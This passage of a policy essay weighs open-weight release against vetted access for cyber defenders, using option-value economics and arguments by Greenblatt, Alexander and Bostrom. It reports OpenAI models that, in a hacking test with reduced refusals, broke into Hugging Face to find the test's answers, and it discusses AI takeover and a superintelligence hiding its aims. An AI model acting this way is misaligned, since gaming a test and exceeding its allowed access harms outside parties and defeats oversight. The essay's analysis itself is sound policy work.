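An identity check also can't guarantee that an approved person will use the access responsibly, or that the person using the account is the one who passed the check. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak members to log in with a physical security key, which makes accounts harder to steal but doesn't stop a dishonest employee from misusing their own. Developers therefore also monitor approved users and limit which systems they may attack.

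### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. The company's own AI monitoring helped detect the attack.

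Responders then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. They wanted AI models to reconstruct the sequence and identify which credentials the intruder had touched, which meant giving the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading commercial models running on the developers' servers, but the safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

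The responders switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would normally have taken days. None of the attacker's data or the credentials in the log left the company's systems. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. It said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

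Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind the attack. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) revealed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried it out during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test. The models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and gone looking for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme and urged other defenders to apply.

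Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a broader conclusion than his company's report. He wrote on X that "secrecy is not the answer" and that all defenders needed powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". He told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". Forlini noted that Delangue's business is built around open-source AI.

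Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting research fellow at King's College London, told CNA that restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can still get capable models. He expected the gap to widen as open models improved. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that the safeguards were giving Chinese developers an opportunity but did not want American companies to remove them. He recommended "controlled capability allocation", which would give different users different access instead of applying the same refusals to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic were already moving toward this approach.

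In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng saw a clear example of open models making defence easier. David Sacks argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform "without issue". Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, made the narrower policy point that Hugging Face could not have used GLM-5.2 if the United States had banned Chinese models. He asked officials to test which models help defenders before restricting any.

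### Whether vetting would have been enough

Olejnik and Delangue were right that safeguards can block legitimate defenders when they most need help. But Hugging Face needed a model that would answer its requests that week, and it could have got one without anyone publishing more weights. OpenAI had been vetting defenders since February, and by May it listed malware analysis among the uses it would approve. If Hugging Face had joined the programme in June, an OpenAI model might well have analysed the log, though this is a guess because nobody has published a test of it.

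Vetting can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) gives a security researcher's account of having their work blocked by Claude in the morning and being approved by Anthropic the same afternoon. That was one person's experience. Anthropic's target for Defense Access is now two days, which is too long to wait while an intruder is inside the network. Hugging Face's advice to prepare a model in advance therefore applies to hosted models too. A company that wants to use one in an emergency should get approved beforehand and try it on an old attack log.

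Even with approval, Hugging Face would not have wanted to send another company the credentials referred to in its log. Staff could remove such secrets first, but they could easily miss one among 17,000 events. Anthropic plans to let some organisations store the records of their use in cloud systems they control, which would reduce this worry but not remove it. A defender who runs an open-weight model also doesn't depend on an account that a developer might suspend. These are good reasons for a large company to keep such a model ready, but a small hospital is less likely to have the hardware, or staff who can set up the model during an attack.

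GLM-5.2 was good enough for this analysis, though it was worse at hacking than the best closed models. So the case supports letting defenders use existing open models more than it supports publishing the weights of Mythos 5 or Astra.

The Hugging Face case is also little evidence of whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face had good reason to publicise how GLM-5.2 helped, while criminals rarely disclose which model they used. Attackers reportedly used another open model against South Korean banks. One case on each side doesn't show who benefits more, and Sacks's argument leaves out attackers' use of open models entirely.

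The case doesn't offer much support for restriction either. The attack came from a closed developer's own models, so withholding their weights from the public had not protected Hugging Face. It also showed that trusted access is risky even when the user is honest, because a less restricted model may itself misbehave. When OpenAI later recreated the situation with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into them in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI now advises Daybreak members to keep less restricted models in isolated environments and monitor them, which takes skills that many of the weakest defenders lack.

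### Who gets in late or not at all

The first members of these programmes were mostly large American organisations. All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners were based in the United States. Members of OpenAI's programme in April included Citi, Goldman Sachs and Cisco, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Starting with these companies makes sense because one fix by Microsoft or Apple can protect hundreds of millions of people, but many people also depend on defenders outside these companies.

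Small firms face a longer wait and more paperwork. A small testing company that wants Red Team Access from Anthropic may have to show a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Independent researchers can't get that level of access at all. Excluding them is a loss, given the flaws outsiders have found through bug bounties.

Independent researchers could not apply for a Mythos model until six months after the first Glasswing partners received one. Epoch estimates that by then, open-weight models had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in hacking. Anyone who waited for Anthropic's approval therefore had little or no head start at Mythos Preview's level of capability, though the newer Mythos models probably gave them one at a higher level. Some researchers similarly complain that Daybreak Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight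 models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by The Vanguard USA.

Volunteer maintainers could apply to Anthropic from the start, but the biggest shortage for many of them is time to deal with the reports they already have. In April Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits as in donations, and in August it announced another $35 million in credits for open-source security. Credits can pay for using a model to write patches, but somebody still has to review them. OpenAI's work with Trail of Bits addresses the shortage of time more directly, because it pays for part of the expert labour.

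Defenders outside the United States depend on American companies and increasingly on the American government. The June export controls covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a European firm that tests power grids would need to pass a review involving the US government to get Specialized Access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion over six months in subsidised access, training and support for water utilities, local governments and others with little money. The scheme started in the United States, and OpenAI plans to extend it to partner countries. A hospital in a country where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services cannot apply, so open weights may be its only way to get a capable model.

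Choosing which defenders get early access affects competition as well as safety, because a security company that gets in can offer its customers better protection than a rival still on the waiting list. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be the best long-term home for this kind of work. Such a body could vet each defender once on behalf of all developers and hear appeals from those it turned away.

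### Measuring the head start

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly report how many flaws their models find. These counts show that the models are useful, but they don't measure how much harm early access prevents. Finding a flaw early prevents harm only if attackers would have exploited it and defenders install a fix first.

Researchers could test part of this by saving a copy of important software when a programme begins. Once an open-weight model matches the one defenders were given, they could use it to search the old copy for flaws. Suppose it finds 100 serious flaws, and users had already installed fixes for 60 of them by the day the model became available to download. The programme would then have fixed at most 60 in time, and perhaps fewer, because ordinary testing might have found some of them anyway. Researchers could estimate how many by searching similar software from outside the programme.

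Results from Firefox suggest that one search for flaws is not enough. After Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair flaws in the browser, GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new ones by November. Some may have been in code written since the repairs, and others may have needed a better model to find. Either way, defenders will probably have to search again with each new generation of models, so they will need early access for as long as models keep improving.

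Comparing break-ins would come closer to measuring harm. Anthropic admitted about 50 organisations in April and 150 more in June, so researchers could check whether the first group suffered fewer serious breaches than the second between those dates. But two months is a short time, and the groups differ in size and industry. Even a fair comparison would need many organisations. If 5 percent of companies suffer a serious breach each year, about four out of 150 would suffer one in six months. A programme that halved the rate would prevent about two of those breaches, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

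A better trial would involve thousands of small organisations. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September and was about to subsidise many more. If it couldn't help every water utility at once, it could choose by lottery which ones to admit first and compare their breaches with those of the utilities still waiting. Judging the drawbacks of early access would also require OpenAI and Anthropic to publish how many approved users they had expelled for misuse and how often their safeguards still blocked legitimate work.

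## Weighing delayed benefits against irreversible harm

A trial of early access would take years, and before its results are in, developers will have to decide whether to publish many models. In the 1970s, economists working mostly with examples about land worked out how to approach decisions in which one option is irreversible and waiting may bring better information.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that permanently changes a landscape. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a redwood forest that the authorities can either keep for recreation or open to loggers, without yet knowing what either use is worth. Arrow and Fisher argued that it is worth paying something to wait for that information, and that anyone counting the benefits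 of logging should subtract something for losing the option to keep the forest. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, called this the "irreversibility effect".

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a formula for the amount to subtract. Let K be the later benefit of having kept the land and D the later benefit of developing it, both still uncertain. Then

option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D]),

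where E is the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what the owner can expect after waiting to learn K and D and then picking the larger. The second is what the owner can expect from picking without that information. The first is never smaller, because an owner who has the information can always ignore it.

Their example is a wild relative of maize, found in a remote part of Mexico, that might help breeders produce a crop that regrows every year. They assumed only a 25 percent chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit, so the average future benefit of preservation was $763 million, against $3.1 billion for development. The option value was still $328 million, so developing the land at once made sense only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

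An irreversible step can still be the right one. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's warning that irreversibility only lowers a project's benefits, which people must still weigh against its costs. According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a firm should commit to a project only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

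### A two-period example

A two-period example with invented numbers illustrates this for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing gives the public a benefit of 10 in each period, but there is a 2 percent chance that the model is dangerous and causes a permanent loss of 800.

Delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to learn whether the model is dangerous. Releasing the model now is worth 20 − 0.02 × 800 = 4. If the developer waits one period and testing reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous, it can publish a safe model and keep a dangerous one private, which is worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. If the developer waits and learns nothing, publishing in the second period would bring a benefit of 10 and the same expected loss of 16. It should then never publish, so waiting is worth 0.

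If the test never rejects a safe model, waiting is better than releasing at once only when the test catches more than about 63 percent of dangerous models. If it misses half of them, waiting is worth 9.8 − 0.01 × 790 = 1.9, which is less than releasing at once.

A rival can also remove the benefit of waiting by releasing an equivalent model at once. The public then gets the same benefits and dangers as if this developer had published, an outcome worth 4. If the chance of this is 65 percent, the earlier figure for ten independent developers, the expected value of waiting is 0.65 × 4 + 0.35 × 9.8 = 6.03.

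| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 4 |
| Wait, with a perfect test | 9.8 |
| Wait, with a test that misses half of dangerous models | 1.9 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 |
| Wait, with a perfect test and a 65% chance that a rival releases at once | 6.03 |

A rival's release can't by itself make waiting worse than releasing, however likely it is, because at worst it brings about the outcome the developer could have chosen anyway. Waiting is worse only if it causes some further loss. With the 65 percent chance, that happens if defenders who are denied access lose more than 2.03 on average, about a fifth of the model's benefit in one period. The loss would come mainly from attackers who steal or distil the model while defenders have nothing as good, since a rival's public release would be available to both sides. Giving vetted defenders early access would reduce this loss without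 publishing the weights.

All the inputs are guesses, and some of them affect the result a lot. If the chance that the model is dangerous were 1 percent instead of 2, releasing now would be worth 12 and waiting with a perfect test 9.9. The better choice changes at about 1.3 percent, and nobody can estimate such a probability precisely enough to know whether a new model is above or below that threshold. The loss of 800 and the 65 percent are just as uncertain.

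The length of the delay is easier to control. In the example, the public gives up half of the benefits while it waits. If the same perfect test took only a tenth of a period, the safe model would still bring 19, and waiting would be worth 0.98 × 19 = 18.62. A developer who is unsure about the probabilities can therefore still improve the outcome by preparing good tests in advance to shorten the wait.

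### When only a release can teach

The example assumes that a developer can learn whether a model is dangerous without publishing it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning in an earlier paper. With dependent learning, only the irreversible act produces the information. For example, an oil company has to drill some wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California. In such cases, the need to learn is a reason for some development.

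Supporters of open weights can similarly argue that some of a model's effects become clear only after its weights are published. Nobody knows in advance what thousands of strangers will do with the model, how cheaply they will remove its safeguards or what useful tools they will build on it.

Fisher and Hanemann would ask whether development is the only way to get the information, and how much development is needed. They thought learning without development was usually the more relevant case for the harms of developing land. A biologist can study a plant's medicinal uses without anyone clearing its habitat. Developers can likewise study a model's dangers without releasing its weights. OpenAI learned something about the worst uses of gpt-oss by retraining it in private, and a hosted release lets a developer see what people ask for while it can still withdraw the model.

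Drilling an exploratory well is also a small step, but a developer can't release weights in an equally small step, because one leaked copy is enough to make them available to everyone. The developer can publish a weaker model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, to learn how people alter and share models, but it will learn much less about a danger that appears only in the stronger one.

### Slow adoption

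The two-period example has one decision and one test. In practice, society learns gradually and can adopt a technology in some places before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this for a whole economy. Every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back.

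A sector with damages δ, measured as a multiple of what it produces with the new technology, should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

This is their condition when the new technology suits every sector equally well. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, so the left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the expected loss, which is the product of the current belief that a disaster is coming (μ), the rate at which it would arrive (λ), the chance that the sector could not switch back (η) and the value of everything the sector would then lose. The technologies' growth rates are g_N and g_O, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

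Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability that one will ever happen, so more sectors should adopt the technology. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 percent. The example also assumes that damages range from one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors that have adopted can't switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year.

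If the technology grows by 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption, even though it makes the technology more valuable, for two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, so the losses grow just as fast as the benefits. And when future benefits are growing nearly as fast as people discount them, the benefits lost by waiting a few years are small by comparison. The result reverses for sectors where the damages are smaller than the output.

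The figures of 40 and 60 years are a poor guide to how long to keep a model's weights private. The starting belief of 20 percent is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and the share of sectors that can't switch back is an assumption. The new technology also starts out no better than the old one, which slows adoption in the early years. Above all, the analysis has one planner deciding for everybody, whereas an AI developer's rivals would publish while it waited 40 years.

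The more useful parameter is η, which is low for a hosted model, because its developer can withdraw it after a disaster, and close to 1 for published weights. A low η makes the right side of the condition small, so society can adopt early. The same reasoning supports offering a capable model as a hosted service quickly and publishing its weights slowly. It also gives a reason not to leave the timing to the developer, because a firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt too soon.

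Two caveats from the paper also apply to AI. The rate of learning in its model doesn't depend on how many sectors adopt the technology, so the model leaves out what can be learned only from a release. If regulators can prevent misuse by other means, faster adoption may be best.

### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined the most serious case, open-weight models that significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if they were all hosted with good safeguards.

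Most of that average comes from a small chance of a very large event. Greenblatt put the death toll of Covid-19 at about 30 million and thought the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An added chance of 0.1 percent works out to an average of 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33 percent a year, or the average pandemic would have to kill about 100 million people. He says that rare, enormous pandemics account for much of the average death toll and that one attack could inspire others. Either could explain the difference, but he doesn't show the calculation. He calls the estimate very uncertain and says it depends heavily on how many would-be attackers are even slightly competent.

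At $1 million to $10 million per life, he valued 100,000 deaths a year at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights, beyond those of hosted access, were that large. With 30,000 deaths, the range would be $30 billion to $300 billion, which the benefits could more easily match.

Greenblatt nevertheless thought releasing such models would probably prevent more deaths than it caused. He gave a roughly 30 percent chance that AI systems would eventually escape human control and take over, and expected perhaps 20 percent of humanity to die from that and other causes connected with AI. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain models and study their internal workings, which might make a takeover less likely. They also let more people see what AI can do. Because a takeover could kill so many people, he thought even an uncertain reduction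 in that risk probably justified the deaths from releasing the models.

His conclusion requires open release to reduce expected deaths from AI only slightly. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, which is 16,000 times 100,000. If a year of open release cut expected deaths by more than one part in 16,000, it would save more people than it killed. But if it raised them by the same fraction, for example by helping outsiders build more capable systems, it would double the harm. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights could have this effect too. Nobody has measured either effect nearly that precisely, so his conclusion depends on a judgement about which is larger.

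One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could keep the most capable models private with little harm to research. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. He also wrote that the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their models. His argument is therefore partly a criticism of how closed developers behave, which they could address without publishing their weights.

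He did not campaign for release, which he described as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he thought a company that published such a model without an impartial decision by others would be acting aggressively. He also did not think people worried about a takeover should campaign against release at this level of capability. He expected to oppose open weights once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help.

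Greenblatt also suggested ways to reduce the harm from release. Removing virology from the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He thought much better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk, though only until AI can help with advanced weapons research. If the two measures worked independently and screening removed 60 percent of the risk, expected deaths would fall from 100,000 to between about 13,000 and 20,000. The benefit to safety research would be almost unchanged, so both measures are worthwhile whether or not he is right about release.

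### Waiting for the first small disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, reaches a similar position on campaigning, but for different reasons. He observes that the public hates to prepare for disasters but reacts strongly once they begin, so urging governments to act in advance takes a lot of effort and usually fails. He concludes that people should do it only when waiting for the "first foreshock", a small early disaster, would be too late.

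He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI passes this test. Such a system would hide its intentions until it was sure of success, so there might be no small disaster first, and researchers may need years to prepare. Criminal hacking fails it because, although attackers might do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

Alexander finds bioterrorism harder to judge. Most attackers have been incompetent, and the median death toll of the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He imagines an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one, and the government then panics and bans everything.

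He thinks the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm the public.

The seriousness of this gap depends on how often attempts occur. If AI-assisted attempts happened at random, averaging one every two years, and the dangerous improvement took six months, there would be a 78 percent chance of no attempt in that time. With an average of four attempts a year, the chance would be about 14 percent. These rates are only illustrations, but they show that the warning Alexander relies on could easily fail to come. People could also fail to recognize an incident as a warning, since investigators may not learn which model the attacker used.

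The reaction to hacking has also been slower than his argument requires. Two months after attackers reportedly used a DeepSeek-powered tool against South Korean banks, the United States still had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. It might respond faster to an attack on American hospitals, but the case is still a reason not to assume that an alarming attack will quickly lead to a ban.

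Alexander's test also needs a condition about permanence, because after the first anthrax deaths a government could forbid new releases but not recall the models already in circulation. Waiting is safe only if nobody could use those models to cause the large disaster, even after training them further. Z.ai's improvement of GLM-5.2 within months shows how much further training can add. For this reason, a danger that would otherwise fail the test may pass it.

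Alexander wrote mainly about how AI safety advocates should use their political influence. A developer can withhold its own weights without political influence, so it can accept his advice to advocates and still delay release.

### What delay can destroy

The case for waiting depends on delay being the reversible choice. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If a government postpones an oil project for five years, nobody gets the oil that would have been available in those years. Precautions can also create permanent dangers and losses. Cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, and a company can't recover money it has spent on new equipment. He writes that environmental policy often deals with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and that the decision depends on how likely and how large the losses are on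 each side.

The two-period example can include such a loss. Waiting with a perfect test is worth 5.8 more than releasing now, but that advantage would disappear if the delay itself carried more than a 0.73 percent chance of an equally large permanent loss of 800. A developer who counts only the irreversible harm of publishing could therefore wrongly decide to wait.

Delaying a release can cause irreversible harm, most clearly when it holds up a medical treatment. If a treatment that would save 1,000 people a year arrives six months late, about 500 people die who would have lived. The developer can still prevent further deaths by ending the delay. If publication causes harm, however, the developer can neither undo that harm nor prevent more of it.

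The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for both caution and speed, depending on whose interests he counted. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays in technology could be best if they reduced *existential risk*, the risk of humanity's extinction or permanent ruin. That argument counts everyone who might live in the future. If civilisation could last a billion years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

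Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive. He compares the launch of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy when

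(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research during a delay, the best wait is usually no more than a few years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and research is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if research progresses very quickly. If progress is very slow, waiting is pointless, much as in the two-period example, where waiting had no value without learning. He often favours moving quickly to the required capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

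The mathematician Olle Häggström called the push for speed abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*, his reply to Bostrom and to an essay by Amodei. In an earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagined a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but Bostrom's arithmetic also favors refusing, because a 1 percent risk of death takes about 146 days on average from someone with 40 years to live. The example is good evidence against taking such risks for small gains, but Bostrom's argument is about a very large gain.

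A stronger objection is that average life expectancy leaves out how the gains and losses are shared. By Bostrom's inequality, a deal that killed 97 percent of people for certain and gave the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would also be worth taking, since the average is 42 years per person, but most people would reject it. The answer is very different for anyone who also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom deliberately left out of this paper.

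Even if he is right about superintelligence, his argument doesn't directly apply to publishing weights. Medical researchers can use a hosted model to look for treatments, so keeping its weights private doesn't stop the research. The only benefit lost is the extra progress that would come from having the weights. That progress may matter to hospitals that can't send patient data to a company, and to countries where no developer offers its service.

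Bostrom's numbers are so large that even this extra progress is hard to dismiss. At 170,000 deaths a day, Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths equal about 14 hours of ordinary mortality. If a year of open release brought forward the end of most deaths by more than 14 hours, it would save more people than it killed. If an attack with an open model led governments to stop useful research for a day, the loss would be larger than the one Greenblatt feared. Calculations with stakes this large can support either policy depending on effects that nobody can measure, so they are a poor basis for a decision about one model.

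Delay could also leave a few people permanently in power, as Weidmann, who wrote the program for removing refusals, fears. If AI becomes essential to the economy, Alexander writes, open weights could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", because an open model is the only kind a user can really own. If a long lead gave a few companies or governments lasting control, waiting would no longer preserve the option of sharing power more equally.

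Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversibility that fits this loss. When people mourn an extinct species, they mean that it was unlike anything else and different in kind from any sum of money. The same is true of what is lost when political freedom ends or people die in an epidemic. Putting both into one calculation as a loss of 800 can help test an argument, but it hides that people must choose which of two very different losses they would rather risk.

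Open weights would only partly protect against concentrated power. They let people use a model without permission, but training the next one takes computing power that few organisations have. A company with the best unpublished model and the largest data centres could stay far ahead of everyone who downloads last year's weights. Publishing weights might still usefully prevent that company from cutting off its critics' access to a model, but competition law, outside audits and public computing centres would address the source of its power more directly.

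Slowing down and spreading power can also go together. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan combined slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and spreading power across more companies and countries. A proposal on that scale would need governments to agree and be hard to enforce. A single developer can apply the same idea to one model by setting an end date for its delay and extending it only if an outside body agrees after seeing the test results.
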